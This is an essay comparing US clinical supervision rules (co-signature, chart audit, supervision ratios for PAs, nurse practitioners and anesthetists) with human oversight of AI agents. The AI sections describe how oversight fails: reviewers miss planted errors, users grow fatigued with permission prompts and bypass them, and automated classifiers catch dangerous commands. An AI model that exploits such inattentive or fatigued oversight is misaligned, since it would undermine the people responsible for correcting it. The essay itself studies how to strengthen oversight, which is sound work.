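# What clinical supervision rules suggest about calibrating oversight of delegated AI agents

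## How medicine delegates work and sets supervision

In clinical supervision, one clinician oversees, and is often responsible for, another clinician's medical work. Health systems depend on it because physicians are too few and too expensive to take every history, write every prescription and monitor every anesthetic. Much of that work goes to delegated practitioners, meaning clinicians who do medical work under another clinician's supervision or under legal limits. Rules set how closely the supervisor must watch them. Legislatures, insurers and hospitals have written many of these rules and loosened some, and researchers have occasionally measured the effects.

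People who use AI agents face similar decisions about which actions an agent may take alone, who checks the others, and when to reduce the checking. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with limited human input. Medicine's rules for supervising people may partly apply to these systems, though almost nobody has tested this directly.

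### The practitioners

Four groups matter most: PAs, nurse practitioners, nurse anesthetists and residents.

A PA (physician assistant or, in a growing number of states, physician associate) has general medical training and usually works with a physician. PAs examine patients, order and interpret tests, diagnose, set broken bones and prescribe, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile *Physician Assistants*. They typically need a master's degree, which takes at least two years after college, and they held about 162,700 jobs in 2024. The physician need not be nearby, and in some rural areas a PA is the main source of primary care at a clinic where a physician is present only one or two days a week.

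A nurse practitioner is a registered nurse with graduate training who diagnoses and prescribes, independently in some states and under an agreement with a physician in others. A nurse anesthetist, who also has graduate training, puts patients to sleep for surgery, monitors their vital signs and adjusts the anesthetic during the operation. In many hospitals, an anesthesiologist (a physician who specializes in anesthesia) supervises this work. Nurse practitioners held 320,400 jobs in 2024 and nurse anesthetists held 53,800, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nurse Anesthetists, Nurse Midwives, and Nurse Practitioners*. The bureau projects 40 percent more nurse practitioner jobs by 2034.

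According to the AMA's *Physicians and nonphysicians*, a resident is already a qualified doctor and trains in a specialty under senior physicians for three to seven years. Supervision of a resident is also a form of teaching and ends when the training does, whereas in some states a nurse practitioner is supervised for a whole career.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians and campaigns against looser supervision, compares clinicians' training by hours of patient care. Its *Training gaps between physicians, nonphysicians are significant* lists 12,000 to 16,000 hours for a physician by the end of residency, 500 to 750 for a nurse practitioner and around 2,500 for a nurse anesthetist. Its *Medical training and scope of practice* lists 2,000 for PAs.

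In *Become a CRNA* (2026), the nurse anesthetists' association (AANA) gives a much higher figure, an average of 9,432 hours of clinical experience for graduates of certified nurse anesthetist (CRNA) programs. At 50 hours a week, that would take about 43 months, and the programs last 36 to 51 months including classroom teaching. The average therefore probably includes students' work as critical care nurses before admission. Georgetown University's program requires at least 2,000 clinical hours, which is close to the AMA's figure. Both associations have a stake in the answer, and hours are a crude measure of skill. Still, a new PA or nurse practitioner has had far less supervised practice than a physician leaving residency, and the supervision rules exist largely to make up for that difference.

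### Who makes the rules

*Legal requirements for supervising non-physician clinicians*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, explains that where state law requires supervision, the practitioner performs only those medical acts that the supervising physician has specifically authorized, and the physician keeps ultimate responsibility for the patient's care. Many states have moved to the looser term "collaboration", and its requirements vary. Some states require a written agreement, and at least one requires monthly contact between the physician assistant and the physician.

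State law sets the baseline. State medical boards generally govern PAs, though some states have a separate PA board, and nursing boards govern nurse practitioners. Payers add their own conditions. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, sets supervision requirements for some of the services it pays for, so it may not pay for an arrangement that state law allows. Accrediting bodies set standards for institutions, and the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education does so for residency programs. Each hospital decides which procedures a given clinician may do there. Within a practice, the physician and the practitioner often write down who does what.

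A practitioner has to satisfy all of these layers at once, so the strictest one governs. *Maryland modernized physician assistant practice. Now, lawmakers should finish the job* (McMullen, 2026) gives an example. Its author, Brandon McMullen, is a PA who looks after roughly 1,400 primary care patients. If the physician listed on McMullen's collaboration agreement retired and no other physician remained on it, Maryland law could force McMullen to stop seeing those patients, even if McMullen's license and competence were unchanged and the clinic and insurers had no objection.

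Even if Maryland had dropped the requirement, a hospital could still have required its own PAs to have an agreement, and that rule would have been just as binding on them. A change in state law therefore determines what practitioners may do, but not necessarily what they do, which often makes the effect of a new statute hard to measure.

### Five kinds of rule

Nearly all of these requirements, whoever writes them, come down to five kinds.

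| Kind of rule | What it limits | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Review of records: a supervisor signs records or orders (co-signature) or reads a sample of them (chart audit) | How much work goes unread, and for how long | Usually after the work; before it, if an order waits for the signature |
| Supervision ratio: a cap on the practitioners, rooms or agents that one supervisor covers at once | How thinly the supervisor's attention spreads | During the work |
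| Task list: a written statement of what the practitioner may or may not do | The range of work | Before the work |
| Presence of the supervisor: in the room, in the building or within reach by phone | How long help takes to arrive | During the work |
| Independence threshold: the hours, cases or judged competence after which supervision shrinks or ends | How long the other limits last | Before the work, and across many cases |

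The timing determines which errors a rule can stop. A task list can keep a practitioner from performing an operation, but it doesn't prevent poor judgement in a task it permits. Someone who reads the record afterwards may well spot the poor judgement, but by then the patient has usually had the treatment. A nearby supervisor can step in during the task if someone notices the problem and the supervisor is free. The independence threshold sets when the other four rules stop applying to a particular person.

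### State law in 2026

Nurse practitioners have gone furthest toward independence. Their national association, the AANP, sorts states into three groups in *State Practice Environment* (2026). In "full practice" states, nurse practitioners diagnose, treat and prescribe under the sole authority of the state nursing board. In "reduced practice" states, the law requires a career-long collaborative agreement with another health provider or limits where nurse practitioners may do some of their work. In "restricted practice" states, the law requires career-long supervision, delegation or team management.

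Becker's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (2026), which uses the association's data, puts 27 states and Washington, D.C., in the full group, 12 in the reduced group and 11 in the restricted group. The restricted group is the smallest, but it includes the three most populous states, California, Texas and Florida. According to AAFP, some states in the full group still require new nurse practitioners to work a set number of hours with a physician first.

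The law still ties most PAs to a physician. The American Academy of Physician Associates (AAPA), their professional body, grades each state as reduced, moderate, advanced or optimal in AAPA's *PA State Practice Environment* (2026). Four of its criteria ask whether the state leaves a matter flexible or to the individual practice:

- which tasks the PA does
- how near the physician must be
- whether a physician co-signs charts
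- how many PAs one physician may work with

A state that meets all four criteria counts as advanced, though three are enough if the law also refers to collaboration. The optimal grade has separate criteria: no legally required relationship with a physician, a PA board or a full PA vote on the medical board, and direct payment to PAs. A lobby assigns these grades, and "optimal" means that the law sets few limits. It does not measure patient outcomes.

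*As Maine Goes, So Goes Massachusetts?* (Hassanein, 2026) reports that eight states had dropped the required supervisory agreement for PAs by mid-April 2026: Iowa, Maine, Montana, New Hampshire, North Dakota, South Dakota, Utah and Wyoming. AAPA's *2026 Session Wrap-Up Webinar* (2026) adds Virginia, Delaware and Alaska, each for certain PAs only, bringing the total to eleven. Virginia and Delaware exempt experienced PAs. Alaska's new law lifts the requirement in many facility-based settings, according to AAPA's *Three Landmark Bills to Modernize PA Practice and Expand Access to Care* (2026), so the same PA may need an agreement in one job but not another.

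States are also dropping their caps on how many PAs a physician can supervise. KFF's *Physician Assistant Scope of Practice Laws* (2021) lists only about 15 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and Washington, D.C.) without a cap, while 36 let the practice decide on co-signature and 40 let it decide the scope of work. The cap was therefore the most common of the three limits in 2021. Kansas removed its cap in 2026. AAPA's *Kansas Moves from 'Supervision' to 'Collaboration'* (2026) presents the Kansas law as a step away from supervision, while the AMA's *April 24, 2026* (2026), a bulletin on state legislation, reports that the law "retains physician supervision and collaboration". Both are right, because a Kansas PA's agreement changes from supervision to collaboration after a set number of clinical hours.

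Supervision requirements are loosening overall, despite organized resistance. AAPA counted 16 enacted bills that loosened or updated PA practice law in the 2026 session. Over the same months, the AMA reported the defeat of bills to remove physician involvement for nurse practitioners in six states and for PAs in five, and of similar efforts for nurse anesthetists in Florida and Mississippi. Most of the defeated bills counted in the AMA's *More than 150 scope-creep bills defeated in 2025* (2025) would have expanded what these professions, or others such as pharmacists and optometrists, may do.

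Much of the push to loosen supervision rules comes from a shortage of clinicians. All three of Delaware's counties are federally designated shortage areas, according to AAPA's *Legislation Signed by Delaware Governor Meyer Will Optimize PA Workforce* (2026), and a federal rural health program awards points to states that meet AAPA's criteria for the optimal grade. After the session, AAPA listed the rural workforce argument among those that had persuaded legislators. A shortage is a respectable reason to change a law, but it isn't evidence that the old supervision was useless. A legislature may drop a rule because the rule prevented no harm or because there were too few physicians to comply with it, and the change in the law doesn't show which. Companies that run short of human reviewers for their AI agents could well face similar pressure, though that is an inference from the clinical case.

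### From practitioners to AI agents

Supervision is separate from ability in both medicine and software. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement, so the developer chooses how much autonomy an agent has. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action, and a weak agent may have a great deal if it runs unattended on a simple job. Their scale has five levels, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the operator level, the user does the planning and calls on the agent for help.

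Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which is roughly the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and which depends on the tools an agent has. In one of their examples, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs unwatched in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. In clinical terms, the first agent has a narrow task list, and the second has a supervisor available. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that a developer, like a hospital, has several separate controls to set.

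An autonomy tier combines such settings. It defines what an agent may do without human approval and which checks apply. At a low tier, an agent might draft a refund for a person to approve. At a higher tier, it might issue small refunds itself while a person reads a sample every week.

People who delegate work to a capable but imperfect agent have to decide how closely to watch it and when to watch it less. Three features of this problem are common to medicine and software. First, the supervisor's time is scarce. A physician who repeated every examination would save no time by having a PA, and a person who rechecks every step of an agent's work saves almost none. Second, the supervisor and the delegate know different things. The PA has seen the patient, while the physician usually has longer training. Similarly, an agent may have read every file in a project whose purpose only its user understands.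 Supervisors can also lack the relevant expertise, which is why AAFP advises a geriatrician against supervising someone who mainly treats children. Third, errors differ enormously in severity. A clumsy note in a chart is a nuisance, while a mistake with an anesthetic can kill within minutes. An agent's errors can likewise range from a badly worded draft to a deleted database.

The clinical rules are worth examining because of this shared structure, and proposals to license clinical AI systems apply the comparison almost literally. But the shared structure doesn't guarantee that the rules would work for AI agents, because some may work on people for reasons that have no counterpart in software, such as a PA's fear of losing a license. Each rule therefore needs to be tested on whether it protects patients at all, and on whether what makes it work would still be present if an agent replaced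 the practitioner.

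## Co-signature and chart audit

Reviewing records is the least intrusive form of supervision, since the supervisor doesn't have to be in the building during the work. The rules differ mainly in how many records the physician must read and whether the physician reads them before or after the patient gets the treatment.

### From prior approval to a sample

In the strictest version, the PA writes an order and nobody carries it out until a physician approves it. The AMA's *Physician assistant scope of practice* (2018), a chart of state laws at the time, has only narrow examples. Iowa let PAs order certain depressant drugs only with a physician's prior approval, and Arizona allowed no refills of some tightly controlled drugs without a physician's written consent. States probably limited prior approval to a few dangerous drugs because it makes every patient wait, including the large majority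 whose orders were fine.

A looser rule lets the order take effect immediately and gives the physician a deadline to review it. In 2018 a Massachusetts physician had 96 hours to review a PA's prescription for a Schedule II drug, the most restricted class that clinicians can ordinarily prescribe. A Hawaii physician had seven working days to review the records of every patient the PA had seen. Even after an order takes effect, the physician can correct a mistaken prescription while the patient is still taking the drug, and tell the PA not to repeat the mistake.

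Other states require review of only a share of the records. California's rule in 2018 required a sample of at least ten charts a month, in at least ten months of the year, and at least 5 percent of the PA's records. States that set a percentage typically require 10 percent, according to AAPA's 2019 position paper *Chart Cosignature*.

A required percentage leaves open which records the physician reads. If the PA picks them, a careless PA can hand over the tidy ones. Random selection prevents this because nobody knows in advance which records the physician will open. Idaho asked for a "representative sample", which is close to random selection. Single Aim Health's *Chart Review Requirements by State (NP Guide)* describes two problems that often arise with nurse practitioners' agreements. Either the agreement calls for "periodic chart review" and no one defines the sample, or the physician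 is willing to read charts but the clinician never sends them in a usable form. Only a small group of states set a clear number for those practices to meet.

The physician can also focus review on the riskiest decisions. Arizona required a system for recording and reviewing every prescription a PA wrote for a Schedule II or III drug, so the physician read all of the risky decisions and could skip the routine ones. Ohio lets the physician choose what to review but specifies what the review involves. Under the Ohio Administrative Code's *Quality assurance system*, the physician reads selected records and orders, judges whether the history and examination support the diagnosis and treatment plan, and gives the PA feedback on prescribing. The two must also have a process for discussing complex cases. They must do all this at least twice in the PA's first year of practice and at least once a year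 afterwards, and keep the records for seven years. The rule doesn't set a percentage of charts to review, so a physician could comply by reading a few carefully or skimming hundreds.

### How many states still require a signature

The AMA's chart counted 20 states that required a physician to co-sign some number or percentage of PA charts, but that figure is out of date. The February 2020 update of AAPA's *The Six Key Elements of a Modern PA Practice Act* (2017) lists 34 of 51 jurisdictions as leaving co-signature to the practice, so 17 did not. KFF's table shows that number had fallen to 15 by June 2021.

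The drop from the AMA's 20 states to KFF's 15 does not by itself show a steady decline in co-signature requirements, because the two counts measure slightly different things and only eleven states appear in both. Kentucky required signatures on a "sufficient number" of notes and let each practice decide what was sufficient. The AMA counted it as a co-signature state, while KFF listed it as leaving the matter to the practice. Hawaii required physicians to review every record but not to sign, so the AMA left it out, while KFF included it.

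Three of those 15, Montana, New Hampshire and Utah, have since dropped the required physician agreement for PAs with enough experience, so an experienced PA there may have no physician whose signature the law could require. Utah lowered its threshold again in 2026, from 10,000 hours to 8,500, AAPA reports. If nothing else had changed, about a dozen states would still not let practices decide on co-signature for experienced PAs, though the true number may well be smaller.

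Chart review without a mandatory signature is much more common. Zivian Health's *NP & PA Collaboration Law* (2026), a survey by a company that sells compliance services, lists monthly review for PAs in North Carolina and Tennessee and quarterly review in Arkansas and Massachusetts. In Kansas, the physician reviews charts weekly for the first 30 days of a new collaboration and periodically after that. Only Pennsylvania's entry specifies co-signature, and the physician's required involvement there falls to the survey's lowest level after a year. States have mostly moved from requiring a physician's signature to requiring that a physician review some charts, or at least have a plan to.

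### The argument over mandates

Physicians' organizations, including the AMA, defend these requirements mainly by arguing that the physician is ultimately responsible for care. A physician who answers for a PA's prescriptions needs a way to find out what they were. AAFP therefore tells supervising physicians to review the clinician's work and records continually, to make sure that directions are understood and that patients get appropriate treatment.

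There's also a decent argument for making review compulsory. Reading someone else's charts brings in little or no money, and the harm it prevents is hard to see. So a busy practice that was free to choose would probably cut chart review before it cut appointments.

The PA profession replies that a uniform rule makes physicians review the wrong notes. AAPA describes co-signature as a way for physicians to show, in the profession's early years, that they were overseeing PAs, and argues that after fifty years each practice can judge for itself what needs a second look. A PA might ask the physician to read the note on a complicated patient, and a physician new to a team might read a portion of everyone's notes until comfortable with them. Signing routine orders takes time away from patients. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, also lets each hospital decide which entries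 need a countersignature, within legal limits.

There is little direct evidence that co-signature changes patient outcomes. AAPA relies on malpractice data. PAs have a low rate of malpractice payments, and a study of private insurance records found less litigation against teams of PAs and physicians than against physicians alone. These figures are reassuring about PAs, but they don't show whether co-signature helps. PAs may see simpler cases, and patients may sue the physician or the hospital instead. Many of the PAs also worked under co-signature rules, so a supporter of co-signature could cite the same figures as proof that it works. A useful test would compare how many errors reach patients when similar PAs see similar patients with and without co-signature.

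### What a sample can find

Even without such a test, it's possible to work out how much a review could find at best. Suppose a share *e* of records contains an error. A reviewer reads *n* records chosen at random and spots a fraction *d* of the errors in them. Each record the reviewer opens then has a chance *ed* of producing a discovery and a chance 1 − *ed* of producing nothing. The chance that all *n* records produce nothing is (1 − *ed*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one error is

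1 − (1 − *ed*)^*n*

Take a PA with 500 records and a physician who reads 10 percent of them, so that *n* is 50.

| Share of records with an error | Chance that a perfect reviewer finds at least one | Chance for a reviewer who spots half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 92% |
| 1% | 39% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

A 10 percent sample will almost certainly expose a PA who gets one record in ten wrong. If the PA gets one record in a hundred wrong, the more realistic reviewer will most likely find no errors, although the 500 records probably contain about five. Rare errors are often the ones that matter most in medicine, because clinicians learn to avoid the common ones.

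The table also makes the audit look more effective than it is, because it shows the chance of finding at least one error, not all of them. Any particular error has a 10 percent chance of landing in the sample, and the reviewer who spots half of the sampled errors has a 5 percent chance of finding it, so 95 percent of errors get through. A small random sample can therefore help estimate how often someone makes errors, but it is nearly useless for catching individual ones.

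The estimate improves over time. If the PA produces 500 new records a month and the error rate stays at 1 percent, a physician who reads 50 of them each month and spots half the errors in those has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error within a year. By then about 60 records contain errors, and the physician has probably noticed three of them. An AI agent that completed 500 tasks a day, reviewed at the same rate, would reach the same point in twelve days, with about 60 faulty tasks. This arithmetic suggests that a company should schedule audits by the number of tasks rather than by the calendar.

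Choosing risky cases can raise the chance of finding an error much more than enlarging the sample does. Suppose that errors turn up in 5 percent of controlled-drug prescriptions and that the physician spends all 50 readings on those. The reviewer who spots half of the errors now has a 72 percent chance of finding at least one, up from 22 percent. But the physician has to guess correctly where the errors are. Reading 50 controlled-drug prescriptions won't uncover a PA's habit of missing skin cancers, so it makes sense to keep some readings random even when most go to known risks.

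### Cervical smears

The same problem is clearer in cervical screening laboratories. A cytotechnologist examines slides of cells under a microscope and calls most of them negative. If one of those calls is wrong, the woman is reassured and the error may go unnoticed for years.

US federal regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 require laboratories to rescreen at least 10 percent of the cases that each screener has called negative. These must include both random cases and cases from women at higher than average risk of cervical cancer, and the laboratory must finish rescreening a case before it reports the result. When a woman is found to have a serious abnormality, the laboratory also reviews her negative slides from the previous five years. These rules sensibly combine the variants that states apply to PAs: a random sample, a targeted sample, a hold on the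 result, and a search that starts from a known bad outcome.

Randomly rescreening 10 percent of the negative slides will catch only about 10 percent of the missed abnormalities, even if the second reader never misses anything. Laboratories in Britain have used a different method, rapid review, in which a second screener looks at every negative slide for roughly a minute. If this quick look finds only 30 percent of the abnormalities that the first screener missed, it still catches three times as many as a flawless rescreening of 10 percent of the slides. If a quick look takes a tenth as long as a full reading, the two methods take the same total time, and rapid review catches more missed abnormalities whenever the quick look is more than a tenth as sensitive as the full reading.

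Whether that carries over to charts or an agent's work depends on how visible the errors are at a glance. An abnormal cell can be seen on a slide, but a wrong diagnosis may look normal until someone reads the history and notices what's missing. A software change can likewise run without error messages and still do the wrong thing. A quick look at everything would probably suit errors that are easy to spot, such as a deleted folder or a payment to an unknown account, with slower reading of a sample for the rest.

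The same regulations limit a screener to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which averages just under five minutes a slide. The laboratory's technical supervisor also sets an individual limit for each screener based on performance. In the formula, the rescreening rule raises *n* and the slide limit keeps *d* from falling. Co-signature laws almost always specify *n* but not *d*. None of the state rules above limits how many charts a physician may sign in an hour.

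### People who approve AI output

Researchers have measured *d* more directly for people who check the work of machines, and the results are poor. Much of this is due to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The effect predates chatbots. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. A tenth of the patients got unnecessary drugs as a result.

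Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 percent to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The AI was a sham and its error rate was high, so the exact percentages won't transfer to a clinic. But the wrong suggestions often misled specialists who were doing the task they had trained for and had the image in front of them.

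A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues more closely resembles co-signature. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 20 practicing primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. One draft misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated vaccination advice. The third did not identify urgent signs of a blood clot. The fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only five physicians noticed. One physician caught all four errors, but at least 65 percent missed each one. Between 35 and 45 percent sent the faulty drafts unedited.

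Afterwards, 90 percent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 percent thought the drafts were safe. Only 20 physicians took part, and they may have been less careful because no real patients were waiting for the replies. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts contained an error, and a reviewer who finds an error in one draft in a hundred has even less reason to stay alert. If the physician auditing the 500 records above caught 35 percent of errors, the best rate for any error in the simulation, the chance of finding at least one would fall to 16 percent.

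Clinicians don't accept everything an AI writes, though. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used only 19.4 percent of the drafts. The system produced a draft for every message, including the 80 percent that got no reply, which added to what staff had to read. Ignoring a draft is different from checking it, and the study's low figure doesn't measure how many errors were in the drafts that people did use. Careful checking also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians and concluded that physicians may spend more time editing the AI's replies than they would have spent writing their own. When proper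 review takes longer than doing the work, people will stop delegating or stop reviewing properly.

### Approving what an agent does

The permission prompt is the closest equivalent to a co-signature for AI agents. The agent proposes an action, such as running a command on the user's computer, and waits for the user to approve it. In principle this is the strictest form of co-signature, because each approval comes before the action.

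Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence that they aren't reading them, since most of the commands are harmless and a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, the company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, and the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

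An automated classifier, a separate model that checks each action, blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions grew longer. The human testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or about one in twenty. Adding a person as a backstop to the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the prompts with the classifier, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had nothing to lose in a test environment, and a developer responsible for a company's live database might read more closely. Still, the drop from 17 to 5 percent comes from comparing people in the same position. We would expect such a drop from approval fatigue, in which people who see many harmless requests start to click without reading. Users' settings are also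 consistent with fatigue, since 62 percent had at some point either bypassed permissions or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

An earlier Anthropic study in 2026 found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, as The Decoder reports. By 750 sessions the share was above 40 percent, according to Blockchain News, yet experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for newcomers. Experienced users seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for moments to step in. This may be better supervision, or an agent that runs with less approval may just give its user more to interrupt. The study's percentages don't settle which, because they don't show whether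 users interrupted at the right moments.

Users also reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of that gap must come from taste, since a user may dislike a safe plan. But a plan comes once, at a natural pause, and in terms the user can compare with what they wanted, whereas a single command comes in the middle of something else and may make sense only to someone who has followed every previous step.

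### Review and signature

A signature can be useful even if it catches no errors, because it identifies the physician who accepted responsibility for the order, which someone investigating a bad outcome will want to know. For this purpose, it hardly matters how long the physician spent reviewing the order. AAPA even asks that, where a signature is compulsory, electronic records let physicians co-sign "quickly and conveniently". That request is reasonable if the signature only records responsibility, but worrying if it is supposed to catch errors. The danger is that a hospital or company will count each signature as a careful review.

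To detect errors, a reviewer has to see the evidence as well as the conclusion. A physician who reads only a PA's note can notice that the treatment doesn't fit the recorded symptoms, but not that the PA forgot to ask about chest pain. The number of items also has to stay low enough for reviewers to remain attentive, which is the reason for the slide limit. Reviewers probably do better if they reach their own view before they see the proposed answer, since Dratsch's radiologists did well on mammograms until a wrong suggestion misled them. Someone also has to act on the findings, so Ohio's requirement for feedback on prescribing may be more useful than a rule about what percentage of charts to review.

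These points are inferences when applied to AI agents, but the most useful one is easy to try. Biro and colleagues and Anthropic both measured their reviewers by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers caught. An organization could do the same with its own staff by mixing harmless fakes into the queue and recording the results for each reviewer and each hour of the shift. If a team catches most of the fakes, its check works. If it catches one in twenty, its approvals only record who is responsible, and the organization would do better to have people review a few plans carefully and leave the individual commands to an automated check, which is unaffected by fatigue.

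## Supervision ratios

Supervisors review charts after the work is done or just before an order takes effect. In surgery, a supervisor may be needed mid-operation and without notice, and one anesthesiologist can't be in two operating rooms at once. Supervision ratios exist to keep the supervisor free to help when a patient needs it.

### The legal limits

Medicare's rule for anesthesia is especially detailed. Under Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings* (2022), an anesthesiologist can bill for "medical direction" of up to four anesthetics at once. For each patient the anesthesiologist must:

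- examine the patient beforehand
- prescribe the anesthesia plan
- take part personally in the most demanding stages, including induction (putting the patient to sleep) and emergence (waking the patient)
- make sure that qualified people do the rest
- check on the anesthetic at frequent intervals
- stay physically present and available for emergencies
- provide whatever care the patient needs afterwards

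The anesthesiologist can't take on other work that would break any of these conditions, although a policy at Children's Hospital Los Angeles includes an exception for a short emergency nearby.

The regulation gives no reason for setting the limit at four, but its conditions suggest that a sensible limit depends on how often different rooms need the anesthesiologist at the same time. An anesthesiologist who must attend every induction and every emergence can cover only a number of rooms small enough that these stages rarely overlap.

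The fees give departments a reason to work close to the cap. A Medicare manual section posted by the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) sets the payment for each directed case at half of what the anesthesiologist would get for doing the case alone. Directing two similar cases therefore pays the same as doing one, and directing four pays twice as much. Noridian's *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, a guide from a Medicare contractor, describes medical direction as a billing category with more physician involvement than "medical supervision." The cap is a condition of payment, so a department that exceeds it loses the direction fee but doesn't necessarily break the law.

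Residents have a tighter limit. Accreditation rules let one anesthesiologist supervise at most two of them, according to *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions* (Epstein and Dexter, 2012). This is probably because residents are still learning, so they need help more often and the supervisor also has to teach.

Japan's anesthesiology society is stricter still. According to *Anesthesia Assistants (Nurses and Non-nurses) in Japan*, it wants one anesthesiologist for each nurse who helps with anesthesia, and no anesthesiologist supervising several rooms. Delegation on those terms adds a second person to watch the patient and lets the anesthesiologist step out of the room, but it doesn't reduce the number of anesthesiologists a hospital needs. Professional bodies and payers have settled on ratios of 1:1, 1:2 and 1:4 for roughly similar work,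 which suggests that the ratios depend as much on staffing and custom as on measurement.

State caps on how many PAs a physician may supervise apply to a looser kind of supervision, in which the physician usually only has to be reachable. Kentucky's statute *Approval of supervising physician*, in force since July 15, 2026, bars a physician from signing agreements with more than four PAs or supervising more than four at once. It also lets a hospital name alternate supervisors, by shift or department, for when the usual physician is unavailable.

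California raised its cap from four PAs per physician to eight on January 1, 2026. Since 2024 it had allowed eight only for PAs who evaluate patients at home. A summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy, *New California Law Increases Maximum Physician-to-PA Supervision Ratio*, links the change to workforce shortages and a trend toward more independent practice. The firm warns that the new cap may put patients at greater risk by leaving physicians less available, and that payers may insist on stricter limits. The law that raised the cap also told the state's PA board to review how practice agreements help or harm patient care, so California made the change without waiting for that evidence.

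### When two rooms need the same anesthesiologist

Epstein and Dexter tried to measure the effects of supervision ratios using all 15,656 anesthesia records from a year of working weekdays in 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia teaching hospital. For each minute, they calculated how many patients needed an anesthesiologist in the room.

Most of the critical moments were planned steps. Induction counted from the patient's arrival in the operating room until three minutes after the breathing tube went in. Nerve and spinal blocks, the insertion of invasive lines, the minutes around turning a patient face down, and the removal of the breathing tube also counted. The rest, about 15 percent of the critical minutes, were emergencies, such as blood oxygen below 90 percent for two minutes or a systolic blood pressure below 70 over ten minutes.

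For each day, the researchers found the largest number of critical moments that overlapped for at least five minutes and compared it with the number of anesthesiologists available at a given ratio. With 24 rooms, one anesthesiologist to two rooms means twelve anesthesiologists, and one to three means eight. They assumed that any free anesthesiologist could help in any room, so a supervision lapse meant that there were more overlapping critical moments than anesthesiologists in the whole group, not just that one patient's own anesthesiologist was busy.

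If each anesthesiologist had supervised two rooms, at least one lapse would have occurred on 35 percent of days, rising to 99 percent of days with three rooms each.

The morning schedule caused most of this. Hospitals try to start their first operations on time and together, and here some rooms began at 6:30 and others at 7:30. The first patient in each room took an average of 22 minutes from entering to being ready for the surgical team, so many rooms needed an anesthesiologist during the same few minutes. Later in the day, start times were more spread out because some operations take an hour and others take five. On at least 96 percent of days, the number of simultaneous critical moments peaked by 8:00 a.m.

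Epstein and Dexter then removed those early critical moments, as if the hospital had staggered its starts or brought in more anesthesiologists for the first hour.

| Days with at least one lapse | One anesthesiologist to two rooms | One anesthesiologist to three rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Whole day | 35% | 99% |
| Without first-case starts | 0% | 14% |
| Without first-case starts, but counting staff needed to cover breaks | 2% | 62% |

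At a ratio of one to two, the problem nearly disappears without any change in the ratio after 8:00. At one to three, the group copes fairly well until lunch, when someone has to relieve the people giving the anesthetics. The hospital would have to hire more nurse anesthetists to cover breaks, which would offset some or all of its savings on anesthesiologists.

These percentages depend heavily on the definition of a critical moment, as the researchers acknowledged. They left out some events that would almost certainly bring an anesthesiologist running, such as a blood pressure of 220/140 for 20 minutes during a one-hour operation, which makes their count too low. However, the count is too high if, as several of their colleagues thought, an experienced nurse anesthetist could handle a routine induction with the anesthesiologist only nearby.

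### The anesthesiologists' objections

The journal printed a letter of protest from the ASA's officers alongside one from Abouleish and Stead, who worked on the society's practice management committee. Their complaint about the word "lapse" is fair, because the study calculated when demand would exceed supply but didn't observe what anyone did about it. In a real hospital, an awake patient usually waits a few minutes for the anesthesiologist. The ASA wanted to distinguish such delays from a lapse during an emergency, which could injure someone. Abouleish and Stead preferred the word "overlaps" and pointed out that the records missed any advice the anesthesiologist gave by phone or on rounds.

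The officers also argued that the study's definitions of critical moments were far broader than Medicare's, and that anesthesiologists stagger starts every day even when the printed schedule doesn't show it. They were worried about the politics too, because some groups were already citing the study as proof that anesthesiologists weren't meeting Medicare's conditions. The letter's footnote referred to the president of the nurse anesthetists' association.

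Epstein and Dexter replied that if anesthesiologists constantly have to stagger cases by deciding which room goes first, overlaps must be common, as their study had found. Their original article had also said that a lapse might mean only a late start.

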